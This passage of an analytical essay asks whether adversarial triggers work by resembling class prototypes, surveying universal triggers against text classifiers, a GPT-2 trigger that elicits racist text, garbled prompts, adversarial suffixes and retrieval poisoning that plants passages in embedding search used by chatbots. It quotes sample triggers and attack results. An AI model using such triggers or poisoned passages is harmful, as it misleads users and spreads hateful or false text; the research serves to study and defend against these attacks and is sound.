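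More useful is their analysis of how much each word reveals about the label. They measured this by entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label once the word is known:

H = −(sum over classes *c* of p(*c* | word) × log₂ p(*c* | word)).

With two classes, a word that occurs equally often in both has an entropy of 1 bit, and a word with 90% of its occurrences in one class has 0.47 bits. The impression words had lower entropy than randomly chosen words in all three datasets tested, which covered sentiment, inference and paraphrase detection. They also had fairly high PMI with their own class. The table gives some of the highest-scoring words in each class and the average percentile of all its impression words, which would be about 50 for words picked at random.

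| Task | Class | High-scoring impression words | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive | beautifully, wonderful, enjoyable | 74 |
| Sentiment | Negative | dull, worst, suffers | 78 |
| Paraphrase | Paraphrase | experts, such, only | 77 |
| Paraphrase | Not a paraphrase | biological, important, drug | 82 |
| Inference | Contradiction | naked, sleeping, tv | 68 |
| Inference | Entailment | human, athletic, martial | 71 |
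| Inference | Neutral | about, treasure, headed | 69 |

The averages are well above chance but far below the 99th percentile, so many impression words are only weakly associated with their class in the data. Either the classifier learned something about these words that simple counts don't capture, or the search exploited accidental properties of the embedding space.

Singla and colleagues tested whether single words from the impressions work as triggers. They took the first word of each inference impression, kept the words that worked best on the impressions of another class, and placed them before real hypotheses from that class.

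| Words from impressions of | Placed before real pairs of | Accuracy before | Accuracy with each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 91% | nap 2%, ballet 5%, olives 9% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 91% | championship 0.1%, aunts 0.5%, semifinals 0.9% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 88% | snakes 9%, nap 14%, hubble 21% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 88% | insects 68%, beatboxing 77%, reclining 83% |
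| Neutral | Contradiction | 79% | championship 65%, arousing 67%, disoriented 69% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 79% | qualities 70%, stressful 70%, coexist 71% |

*MINIMAL* swaps the entailment and contradiction results in its discussion, but the starting accuracies show which pairs the researchers attacked. With that corrected, the table agrees with Wallace and colleagues that words for contradiction and neutral can make a classifier mislabel an entailment pair, while words for entailment have very little effect.

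This is the best evidence that a trigger can be part of a class summary, since the same procedure produced both. But a single word from the summary, "nap", cut accuracy from 91% to 2%. The other words were hardly needed, so it is misleading to say that the trigger works by resembling the class as a whole.

### Triggers that change the right answer

A changed label is not always an error, although we have counted it as one so far. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) found this in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, where they attacked a fact-checking classifier that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They searched for single words to put in front of the claim, and took the three best words for each of the six possible label changes. Eight of these 18 were negation words such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither".

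Adding "nothing" to the front of supported claims lowered the classifier's F1 score on them from 0.938 to 0.017. But a claim that begins with a negation may mean the opposite of the original. If so, "refuted" is the correct answer, and the trigger shows that the classifier handles negation correctly. The same may be true of "nobody" in the inference attacks. *HotFlip* had already pointed out that changing a word often changes the meaning of a text, so we should expect a different label.

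Some cases are less clear. "Nothing" followed by a complete sentence is ungrammatical, and a reader might ignore the extra word. The most damaging trigger was "only", which lowered the F1 score to 0.014. Adding "only" can change what a claim implies without reversing it.

To find out how much of the effect was genuine error, Atanasova and colleagues added a second goal to the search, which was to find triggers that a separate model judged to leave the claim's meaning roughly unchanged. The ten best triggers for turning "supported" into "refuted" left an average F1 score of 0.060 without this goal and 0.702 with it. Most of the drop in F1 in this direction therefore seems to have come from words that changed the claim's meaning.

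The classifier still made some genuine errors. Atanasova and colleagues had a language model write fluent claims containing the triggers, and annotators then decided the correct label for each. The classifier scored 0.635 on claims written around the meaning-preserving triggers and 0.866 on ordinary claims. But the annotators often disagreed about the labels. Their agreement score was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

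A trigger that changes the right answer provides little evidence about prototypes, because any competent reader would respond to it, whether they compare texts with an average, remember examples or follow the grammar.

### Typical words against extreme words

Arockiaraj and colleagues tested typical words directly, although their aim was to produce triggers that sound natural. They compared their method with several simpler ones on film reviews. One baseline used the most frequent words of the target class, which is about as close as three words can come to summarizing its typical features.

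| How the researchers chose the words | Trigger toward negative | Accuracy on positive reviews | Trigger toward positive | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | | 91% | | 89% |
| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 9% | vividly thought-provoking captivating | 9% |
| "Random" | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11% | captivates unforgettable sensual | 20% |
| Most frequent words | bad, much, characters | 38% | good, funny, comedy | 44% |

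Against positive reviews, a cruder search did almost as well as the gradient search. The researchers drew candidate words at random from the vocabulary and kept those with the best effect on the loss. They also seem not to have barred sentiment words, since "pointless" and "lifeless" appear in the results. The comparison therefore shows that strong triggers are easy to find when sentiment words are allowed, not that arbitrary words work.

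The frequent words flipped many reviews, so typical features have some effect, but rarer and more extreme words worked much better in both directions. A rule based on distance along a direction predicts this difference, and so does the version of the prototype account in which the trigger has to overshoot the class mean. The simpler idea that the best trigger imitates an average member of the class does not predict it.

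These triggers, too, can change a text's meaning. Arockiaraj and colleagues' method produced the trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a review that opens with those words and goes on to praise the film is no longer clearly positive. The trigger failed on some reviews that turn from criticism to praise, such as one calling a film "frustrating and still oddly likable". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the classifier gives more weight to what follows words such as "but" and "still". If so, the classifier does more than add up positive and negative words.

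Newer language models can be misled by strings with no apparent connection to any class. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) used three small language models as classifiers by comparing the probabilities of answer words such as "yes". They trained one suffix to lower accuracy on five tasks at once, and excluded the answer words from it. Their four-token suffix for Qwen2-1.5B was "dash OleDb dangling haste". It lowered accuracy from 91% to 74% on sentiment and from 77% to 49% on paraphrase detection, but only from 64% to 58% on physical reasoning.

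Because the suffix had to work against every label in five unrelated tasks, it can't be a summary of any one class. Suffixes found with Wallace and colleagues' search method had almost no effect in the same test, where the model saw no worked examples, so the newer models don't simply share the old ones' weaknesses. On all five tasks, ten-token suffixes lowered Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy less than four-token ones did, perhaps because good long suffixes are harder to find. One of the suffixes in *FlipJev*, "question: is below 'no' accurate", flipped the labels of 14 of 30 emails and reads more like a garbled instruction than a list of features.

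### Do weak cues add up?

These results leave two possible explanations of how a trigger works. It could combine several features that together make a text resemble the class, or it could contain one cue that happens to predict the label. Family resemblance, as Rosch and Mervis measured it, depends on a combination of attributes, and no single attribute could give a member a high score. If triggers work the same way, several weak cues should be as effective as one strong cue, and removing any one of the weak cues should only partly weaken the trigger.

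The effect of trigger length gives a rough test. The table uses Wallace and colleagues' figures for positive reviews. The last column assumes that reviews are normally distributed along the direction between the classes and that the trigger shifts each one by the same amount.

| Trigger words | Accuracy on positive reviews | Implied shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 46% | 1.2 |
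| 3 | 29.1% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 13% | 2.2 |

One word produces more than half the shift that ten words do, although the later words still help. If the classifier simply averaged its word vectors, ten equally strong words in front of a 20-word review would make up a third of the average, and one word would make up a twenty-first. Ten words should then have about seven times the effect of one, but they have less than twice the effect.

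Changing a single word can also flip a transformer classifier's prediction. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, tried replacing one word of a text with every word in the vocabulary of a BERT classifier. The strongest 0.1% of words could flip up to 49.4% of film reviews and 38.7% of news articles. Even among ordinary words, 95% could flip at least 12.4% of the reviews. These figures overstate what a universal trigger could do, because a flip counted if the replacement worked at any position in the text. Each replacement also removed a word, so replacing "brilliant" with "table" might flip a review even if "table" isn't negative.

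Longer texts seem to need more cues. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) reports that replacing the most influential word flipped the label of fewer than 10% of long product reviews, and that replacing groups of words flipped more. In question answering, Wallace and colleagues found that removing any single token from a trigger weakened it against the model they had made it for. Both results suggest that cues can combine, especially when the rest of the text gives strong evidence for another answer.

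A single cue can also be a typical feature. Xu and colleagues found that repeatedly inserting "online" made a classifier label business news as technology news. Readers would reasonably expect the word in a technology article, so the classifier had learned a real feature of the category but gave it too much weight. The two readings therefore differ less in which trigger words they predict than in how they predict those words combine.

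That can be measured. Let Δ(a) be the change in the log-odds of the target label when a researcher adds word *a*, and Δ(a, b) the change when the researcher adds both *a* and *b*. The interaction between the words is

Δ(a, b) − Δ(a) − Δ(b).

If the words contribute independently, the interaction is zero. If the classifier responds to a combination of features that resembles the class, the interaction should be positive for words that typically occur together. A negative interaction would mean that one word makes the other redundant, as the diminishing returns from longer triggers suggest. The test would need words that the classifier actually uses. A classifier may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with a label in its training data, and *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding misleading cues, distinguishes these from the rest.

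Even a positive interaction would not prove that the classifier compares texts with a class mean, because the combined words might only push reviews along the direction between the means. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Singla and colleagues measured how far reviews were from the class means before and after adding a trigger.

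## Does a trigger for text generation lie close to the text it was made to produce?

Wallace and colleagues also made a trigger for GPT-2, which writes text instead of choosing a label. They collected examples of racist text and searched for a string that made GPT-2 likely to write them. The search found three garbled words followed by the name of a racial group, and GPT-2 tends to continue this string with racist text.

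Subhash and colleagues used the trigger to test their conjecture that a trigger behaves like a vector in the region of its target text. They suggest that the best trigger is the vector that best represents all the text an attacker wants. If "best represents" means having the lowest average squared distance to those texts, that vector is their mean, and the conjecture is a version of the prototype explanation.

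### Ten groups of sentences

The researchers compared ten groups of sentences in the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The first group contained the trigger and three variants that ended by naming other racial groups. The second contained the target text, and the third contained racist text that the search had not used. ChatGPT wrote the other seven groups. One contained random English sentences, four contained positive sentences about Black people, white people, Asians and Muslims respectively, and two contained sentences about climate change and Donald Trump respectively.

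For each sentence, they averaged the final-layer hidden states of all the tokens. They applied UMAP, an algorithm that maps points into fewer dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. On a three-dimensional map, the triggers, the target text and the unseen racist text formed a tight cluster, apart from the other groups. They also varied UMAP's settings, used up to 250 dimensions, and tried four measures of distance (Euclidean, Manhattan, Chebyshev and Canberra). On average, the trigger was closest to the target text and the unseen racist text.

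The result for unseen text suggests that the trigger wasn't close only to the sentences used to find it. It was also farther from the positive sentences about racial groups than from the racist text. If it had been close to the racist text only because both mention such groups, it should have been about as close to the positive sentences.

This only partly controls for shared words, because the groups also differ in style. ChatGPT wrote all the comparison sentences but apparently none of the racist ones. The triggers and the racist text might have clustered partly because neither reads like ChatGPT's prose. A fairer comparison would use racist and positive sentences of similar length and style.

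### Why a group can look closer than it is

Subhash and colleagues measured the average distance from the trigger to the members of each group, but the prototype explanation is about the distance to the group's mean. For a trigger with vector *t* and a group with mean μ, the two are related by

average of ‖*t* − *x*‖² = ‖*t* − μ‖² + average of ‖*x* − μ‖²,

where both averages are over the members *x* of the group. The last term is the group's spread, which has nothing to do with the trigger. In this example, the trigger lies at (0, 0):

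| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | (5, 2) and (5, −2) | (3, 6) and (3, −6) |
| Distance from trigger to mean | 5 | 3 |
| Spread | 4 | 36 |
| Average squared distance from trigger | 29 | 45 |
| Average distance from trigger | 5.4 | 6.7 |

The trigger is closer to B's mean, but A looks closer because its members are packed more tightly. Target texts on a single theme probably form a tighter group than random English sentences, so the comparison would favor them wherever the trigger lay. This is less of a problem in the comparison with climate change sentences, which also share a theme.

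UMAP makes the distances even harder to interpret because it mainly preserves which points are neighbours and can stretch or shrink the gaps between groups. Using 250 dimensions does not restore the original distances, and the four measures are not independent checks because they all use the same distorted map. The researchers also tried PCA and t-SNE, but presented UMAP because they found it the most useful. They acknowledge that dimensionality reduction may give an incomplete picture. They could have avoided the problem by calculating distances directly from the original vectors.

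A more basic problem is that most of the vectors in the average have no effect on how GPT-2 continues the trigger. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the final-layer hidden state at the last position. Earlier tokens influence that state through attention, but their own final-layer states are used only to predict tokens already in the trigger.

Using only the last position would create a different problem. GPT-2's output layer W turns the final hidden state *h* into token scores. If two inputs lead to the same probabilities, their scores W*h* can differ only by a constant added to every token's score. With about 50,000 tokens and only 768 entries in *h*, this almost always means that the two hidden states are the same. A trigger that gave the same probabilities as a natural prompt would therefore almost always have the same final hidden state, whatever happened in earlier layers. This closeness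 would result from the trigger's success, so it could not explain that success. A useful test would have to compare hidden states from earlier layers.

### What happens when the words change

Subhash and colleagues also reordered the trigger's four words and read what the model wrote. Only six of the 24 possible orders produced coherent racist text. Five of the six orders ending with the name of the racial group produced such text, compared with one of the other 18.

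However, racist text became less frequent when the researchers deleted words from the left, and the last word alone failed to produce it.

A simple average ignores word order, but the hidden states partly reflect it, so shuffled triggers would have somewhat different averages. The researchers don't report whether the six orders that worked were closer to the target text than the 18 that failed. If all 24 were about equally close, closeness could not explain why most failed.

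The researchers then changed the last word. Names of other racial or religious groups led to offensive text about those groups, and so did nationalities such as "Americans" and "Russians", which did not appear in the target text. Of 100 random English words, only five ("barrage", "pound", "dangerous", "fiery" and "atheist") led to problematic text. Offensive words from the target text did not reliably produce problematic text.

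The trigger's garbled words thus seem to make hostile text more likely, and whichever word comes last seems to supply its subject. The target text's own mean can't explain why the trigger works for nationalities that the text never mentions, even if each new word moves the trigger to another region of hostile text, as a defender of the prototype explanation could argue. All these tests used a single trigger, and Subhash and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise.

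### Close to both sides of an argument

The researchers repeated the distance test with two more triggers. One, "Doctors vaccinated GOvacc Poison Stop asserting Blueprint", was meant to produce anti-vaccination text. The other, "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally", was meant to produce claims that the Earth is flat. Both were close to their target text, but also to sentences that argued the opposite. GPT-2 sometimes continued them with text in favour of vaccination or against the flat-Earth theory.

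This fits the conjecture in one respect, because the triggers were close to both kinds of text and produced both. But shared words can explain it just as well, since someone who denies that the Earth is round will often use the same words as someone who asserts it. The average hidden state seems to reflect a text's topic more than its stance, and the attacker wanted a particular stance.

The flat-Earth trigger came from Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*. They print two continuations for it. One says that the Earth is spherical, and the other describes "a flat, rectangular sphere". They searched for GPT-2 triggers on four topics, using target sentences that supported a claim, opposed it, or mixed the two. The table gives the average success rate of 50 triggers in each case. PizzaGate is a conspiracy theory about a pizzeria in Washington.

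| Claim | Supporting | Mixed | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are safe | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Human-caused climate change is real | 85% | 86% | 73% |
| The Earth is flat | 17% | 19% | 6% |
| PizzaGate is real | 17% | 50% | 39% |

On average, triggers for the two widely discussed topics worked much better than triggers for the two niche ones, but individual triggers varied a lot. The best trigger in favour of a flat Earth succeeded 75% of the time.

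The calculation for nearest-class-mean classifiers suggested that a strong trigger would flip texts from a narrow category more easily than texts from a broad one. That does not conflict with these results, where the narrow category is the target. Niche topics have a mean, as broad ones do, so the lack of a centre can't explain the difference between them. A few tokens may not be enough to reach the centre of a niche topic, or GPT-2's training data may have contained too little flat-Earth text for the model to write it readily.

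Heidenreich and Williams also found that the most common word pieces in their flat-Earth triggers included "Hitler", "Illuminati" and the meaningless "fff". The first two are hardly typical of flat-Earth writing, although "Illuminati" is typical of conspiracy theories in general.

### A prompt need not resemble its continuation

The conjecture is that a trigger lies close to the text it produces. This makes some sense for GPT-2, because racist text is often followed by more racist text. But a question doesn't usually resemble its answer. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) note that their garbled prompts need not be close to the text they produce.

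They started with an ordinary prompt *p*\*, sampled 100 responses from the model, and searched for another string *p* that made the same responses likely. They compared the two prompts by their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(*p*\*‖*p*) = average over responses *d* to *p*\* of [log P(*d* | *p*\*) − log P(*d* | *p*)].

P(*d* | *p*) is the probability that the model gives response *d* to prompt *p*. The divergence is zero if the two prompts produce the same distribution of responses.

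For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the responses, it gave "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. With natural logarithms, a typical response is about 40 times less likely after the garbled prompt than after the original, but over 200 million times less likely after GPT-4's guess. The second figure is so large partly because small differences add up over a long response.

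These results suggest a better version of the conjecture. A trigger might produce hidden states like those of natural text that would lead to the same continuation, even if the trigger isn't close to the continuation. Research on garbled prompts lets us check this.

### What garbled prompts contain

Many garbled prompts still contain words related to the text they produce. For example, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" keeps the original prompt's topic, aerating soil, and most of its request. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) studied 208 ten-token strings, each of which made Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same continuation as a natural prompt. One string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued it with "attack the body's own tissues".

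The last token was by far the most important. The researchers could delete at least one token from 73% of the strings without changing the continuation, but they could almost never delete the last one. It also usually formed a natural pair with the first token of the continuation, as in "they attack". Some of the other tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords at least loosely related to the topic. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada", much as changing the last word of the GPT-2 trigger changed the target of the abuse in the output.

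Shuffling the tokens almost completely changed the continuation. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the average overlap with the original was 0.03, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. For natural prompts with unnecessary tokens removed, the figures were 0.02 and 0.03. Melamed and colleagues found that their garbled prompts were less sensitive to token order than natural ones in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, somewhat more sensitive in Mistral, and not clearly different in Vicuna.

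Garbled strings can also carry detailed information. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled versions of short passages that models could translate back into the originals. They then asked other models ordinary questions about the garbled passages. One test used facts about invented things, so the models could not answer from memory, and the other used simple arithmetic problems.

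| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled, with special characters inserted | 54% | 27% |

The garbled versions kept 82% of the original accuracy on the first test and 62% on the second. The search started from the shuffled words of the original, and many of those words remained in the garbled versions. Performance was much worse when the researchers removed the original words. The models therefore seem to identify the meaningful words and partly recover how they fit together.

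This suggests a simpler explanation, which is that generation triggers work like ordinary prompts. They contain keywords that set the topic and a last token that leads into the continuation. The keywords may well bring the average hidden state closer to the mean for texts on that topic, but being near that mean does not explain why the last token matters so much, or why the order of the same words can determine whether a trigger works.

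### Same output, different internal activity

If a garbled prompt works because it reaches the same region as natural text, the two should produce similar activity inside the model. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared human and machine-made prompts for recalling facts. One machine-made prompt, meant to make a model name the continent where a place is, consisted of the place's name followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". Machine-made prompts drew the right answer from OPT-1.3b, an open model, 46% of the time on average, compared with 29% for human prompts.

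The researchers measured the overlap between the units that two prompts activated inside the model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. The machine-made prompts also tended to activate units that respond to computer code and unusual characters. The overlap between types was higher in OPT-1.3b than in a smaller model, so the difference may shrink as models grow.

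Their other main result is a bigger problem for the distance test. For pairs of human prompts, the similarity of their embeddings predicted fairly well how often they led to the same answer, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.58 in the two models. For pairs of one human prompt and one garbled prompt, the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.18. If this holds for triggers, a garbled string's distance from natural sentences is a poor predictor of whether it will have the same effect. However, Kervadec and colleagues compared input embeddings, and the final-layer hidden states that Subhash and colleagues used may be more informative.

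The difference in activity is also easy to detect in newer models. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained simple classifiers to distinguish natural prompts from their garbled counterparts using the last token's hidden state. The classifiers were highly accurate even when they used only a few of its entries. Classifiers trained to separate two sets of natural prompts did little better than chance.

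However, a detectable difference may have little effect on the output. The researchers set the most distinctive entries to zero and checked how much the model's predictions changed. In most layers, the change was about as large for natural prompts as for garbled ones. Predictions for garbled prompts did not depend especially on those entries, so the model may process both kinds of prompt with many of the same mechanisms.

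*The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found a clearer difference for soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that need not correspond to any tokens. Instructions and worked examples changed the model's sentence representations in its middle layers, but optimised soft prompts acted mainly in later layers. An attacker limited to real tokens may not be able to reproduce this pattern.

Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found evidence of closeness. They compared a model's internal vectors for a garbled passage and its original as the model processed a question about them. The vectors became much more similar when the model reached the relevant words in the question. Part of this increase was probably inevitable because the question was the same for both passages. Comparing the garbled passage with an unrelated one, with the same question after each, would show how much of the similarity came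 from the garbled passage's meaning.

The evidence suggests that garbled and natural prompts can have the same effect even when they lie in different parts of the model's representation space. This counts against the idea that a trigger must lie near the centre of a category, but it is consistent with the nearest-class-mean rule, which gives the same label to everything on one side of a boundary.

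### Why the search finds nonsense

The garbled look of these strings might seem to suggest that they approximate some average that no real sentence matches. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, give a simpler explanation. To find the prompt *q* that most plausibly led to an answer *a*, we can use Bayes' rule:

P(*q* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *q*) × P(*q*).

The usual searches maximise only P(*a* | *q*), the probability of the answer given the prompt, and not P(*q*), the probability of the prompt as a piece of text, so they do not favour fluent prompts. The best string a search can find is likely to be garbled because there are far more garbled strings than fluent ones.

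Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this on 371 question-answer pairs with a small Llama model. The usual search, which optimizes only for the answer's probability, often found strings that made the answer much more likely than the real question did, but these strings were far less fluent than the question. A method that also accounted for the probability of the prompt itself found much more fluent prompts, which made the answer only slightly less likely than the real questions did. As with the triggers for text classifiers, searching only for a given output tends to produce extreme strings rather than typical ones.

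### Testing for a cause

Subhash and colleagues did not intervene on GPT-2's hidden states, so we can't tell from their study whether closeness to the target text makes the trigger work. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, comes closer to testing this by searching for suffixes that reproduce a chosen shift in the hidden states. The shift ran along the difference-of-means direction from English to German. In Gemma-2-2B, these suffixes made the model answer in German for 87% of prompts, compared with 37% for suffixes optimised to produce a German opening sentence. A shift of twice the distance between the means worked best, which fits the prediction that a good trigger overshoots the prototype. But Akar fitted a separate suffix to each prompt in this comparison, and the results support an explanation based on direction at least as well as one based on closeness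 to a prototype.

Heidenreich and Williams's triggers would allow a simpler test, because they found 50 for each topic and stance, and some worked far better than others. Researchers could collect natural passages that lead GPT-2 to write flat-Earth text, average their last-token hidden states in the middle layers, and measure each trigger's distance from that average. If the prototype explanation is right, closer triggers should succeed more often, and any shuffle that stops a trigger from working should also move it away from the average.

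## Can a string be made to match the centre of a topic in a search system?

The prototype explanation is hard to test on GPT-2 because nobody knows whether GPT-2 classifies anything by its closeness to a prototype. Embedding-based search avoids this problem because it selects results by closeness. An embedding model turns every stored passage into a vector in advance. When a user types a query, the model turns that into a vector too, and the system returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to it, usually by cosine similarity or the dot product. Chatbots often use the same kind of search to look up documents before they answer.

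The search system is designed to rank passages by their nearness to the query, so a passage that comes close enough will appear in the results whatever its content. The open question is whether a short string can bring a passage close to the centre of a whole topic.

In 2020, Congzheng Song, Alexander Rush and Vitaly Shmatikov described "semantic collisions", texts with unrelated meanings that a model rates as similar. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues targeted broad sets of queries by adding a few specially made passages to a large collection. The search system returned these passages for queries that the researchers had not used to make them. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested nine embedding models with a stronger method for finding such strings and examined how close the strings came to the theoretical optimum.

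### Why the best target is an average

Suppose an attacker wants a planted passage to reach the top ten results for as many queries on a topic as possible. For a query with vector *q*, the passage's vector *p* must be more similar to *q* than the tenth-best passage already in the collection. The attacker usually can't see the collection, so Ben-Tov and Sharif replace this goal with a simpler one, which is to maximise the average similarity to a sample of N queries on the topic. If similarity is the dot product,

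(1/N) × (sum over the queries of *q*·*p*) = μ·*p*,

where μ is the mean of the query vectors. The same algebra made Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance scores equivalent to similarity to an average member. Cosine similarity first scales every vector to length 1, and the right-hand side becomes ‖μ‖ × cos(μ, *p*). This is highest when *p* points in exactly the same direction as μ.

The attacker computes the mean. The search system doesn't store it, and the model need not have learned a category such as "questions about mortgages".

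The formula also gives the highest average similarity to the queries that any passage can achieve, which is ‖μ‖. For a large set of queries, ‖μ‖ = √c, where c is the average cosine similarity between pairs of queries. For a narrow topic with c = 0.81, a passage in the direction of the mean reaches an average of 0.9. For a broad set with c = 0.09, the highest possible average is 0.3, and ordinary passages will usually score higher than that for the queries they answer.

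A passage can have a high average similarity to the queries and still miss the top ten. Suppose two queries lie at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), and a passage needs a similarity above 0.95 to appear. A passage in the direction of the mean has similarities of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45, so it appears for none of the queries. A passage at (1, 0) has a lower average but appears for two. Aiming at the mean therefore works badly when a topic splits into separate groups. For attacks with several passages, Ben-Tov and Sharif group the queries with k-means and aim one passage at each group's mean. Within a single topic, similarity to the mean was a good guide in practice, since passages more similar to the mean tended to appear for more queries.

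### One query, one topic and every topic

The main experiments used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. Each planted passage was a message the attacker wanted to promote, followed by a string of 100 tokens. The researchers had full access to the models, so their results describe a worst case.

When the attack targeted a single known query, the planted passage became the top result for all 50 queries tested on all nine models. The message alone never reached the top ten, while the message followed by a copy of the query reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model. The strings could make a passage more similar to a query than the correct answer was. In the model E5, a query about the name of a fictional cowboy's horse had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the planted passage and 0.91 with a passage that gave the horse's name.

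For the topic experiments, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight nouns, including "Potter", "vaccine", "mortgage" and "Boston", and treated the queries containing each noun as a topic. They used half of these queries to find the strings and the other half to test them. They also ran a broader attack, using 25,000 queries on a wide range of subjects to find the strings and about 7,000 others to test them. The table shows the percentage of unseen queries for which a planted passage reached the top ten. The last column shows the results when the planted passages are replaced with vectors placed exactly at the query means.

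| Model | Similarity | One topic, 1 passage | One topic, 10 passages | All queries, 100 passages | All queries, 100 exact means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9 | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99 | 99.9 | 54 | 62 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29 | 61 | 13 | 39 |
| MPNet (dot-product version) | Dot product | 25 | 56 | 6 | 19 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51 | 79 | 19 | 81 |
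| E5 | Cosine | 43 | 70 | 10 | 47 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17 | 45 | 3 | 11 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12 | 38 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| MPNet (cosine version) | Cosine | 5 | 27 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

In six of the nine models, ten passages, about one in a million, reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on a topic. *TROPT* (2026) repeated the Harry Potter test with the same objective, and ten passages again reached the top ten for most of the unseen queries.

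However, each of the ten passages targets a different mean, so only the single-passage column tests the centre of a whole topic. Excluding the two Contriever models, one passage reached between 5% and 51% of the unseen queries. A topic such as "mortgage" seems to be as much several neighbouring groups of queries as a single group.

The strings still worked, though less often, on the test queries least similar to the queries used to find them. When Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the least similar 30%, success fell from 64% to 57% for "iPhone" and from 72% to 59% for "mortgage".

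Attacks on all queries at once were much harder. In most models, a single passage did not reach the top ten for any unseen query. With a hundred passages, the attack reached the top ten for 6% to 19% of queries in four models and less than 4% in three others. Only the Contriever models were far above this range. These results fit the prediction that a strong trigger covers narrow categories more easily than broad ones.

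### The text at the centre is not typical text

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested on E5 whether a good summary of a topic lands near its centre. For each group of queries, they took the best real result for each query and had a language model write one summary of these results. They then added the summaries to the message in place of the strings.

| Text added to the message | "Potter" queries | "Mortgage" queries |
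|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Sample queries | 5% | 1% |
| Summaries of the best results | 18% | 2% |
| Strings found by the search | 81% | 72% |

The strings are mostly gibberish, although they tend to include some words from the topic. One for Harry Potter contained the surname of the actor who played him and the word "trilogy". So a mostly gibberish string can lie closer to the centre of a topic than a sensible summary. This supports the earlier suggestion that we can't tell whether a string is prototypical for a model by reading it.

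These strings are much longer than the three-word triggers that fooled film-review classifiers. Similarity to the mean rose with the number of tokens and levelled off above about 200. But when Ben-Tov and Sharif tried ten-token strings on E5, these kept most of the success of the longer ones, so a hundred tokens are not essential for reaching a narrow topic, at least in that model.

### Limits of strings and limits of centres

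An attack can fail because no available string reaches the mean of the query vectors, or because reaching it wouldn't help. Ben-Tov and Sharif separated these possibilities with a hypothetical "perfect" passage whose vector lies exactly at the mean. No text needs to produce this vector, so the calculation shows how much an attacker could gain from reaching the mean.

In the topic experiments with ten passages, real strings achieved most of the success of the perfect passages in every model. So for narrow topics, the difficulty of finding suitable tokens reduces the attacker's success only modestly.

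When the attack targets all queries at once, how far the strings fall short of exact means depends on the model. In Arctic, the strings were the main obstacle, since they reached only 19% of the queries and exact means would reach 81%. In MiniLM, the strings reached 0.9% and exact means would reach only 1.3%, because a hundred means cannot cover such varied queries. Better strings would have gained the attacker almost nothing there. On a second collection, built from questions about Wikipedia, the gap between strings and exact means was again large for E5 (45% against 85%) and small for MiniLM (4% against 5%).

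The perfect passage is a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit, because it maximises average similarity rather than the number of top-ten places, and k-means may not divide the queries in the best way. Real passages also have to carry the attacker's message, unlike the hypothetical ones. This probably explains only a little of the gap between them, since leaving the message out raised average success from 53% to 59% in a small test on three topics.

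### Why some models are easier to attack

The same cosine similarity can indicate different degrees of closeness in different models. The promoted messages were unrelated to the 50 single queries, yet their average cosine similarity to those queries was 0.69 in E5, compared with 0.02 in MiniLM. E5's embeddings occupy a narrow part of the space, a property called anisotropy. One string had a similarity of 0.975 to the mean of the Harry Potter queries in E5, which is less impressive given that these unrelated texts averaged 0.69.

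Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, among models that use cosine similarity, those with more crowded embeddings tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that an attacker needs more passages to cover queries spread over a wider region. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found a similar pattern on MS MARCO, with a correlation of 0.91 between average cosine similarity and the success of planted passages, though this is based on only a few models.

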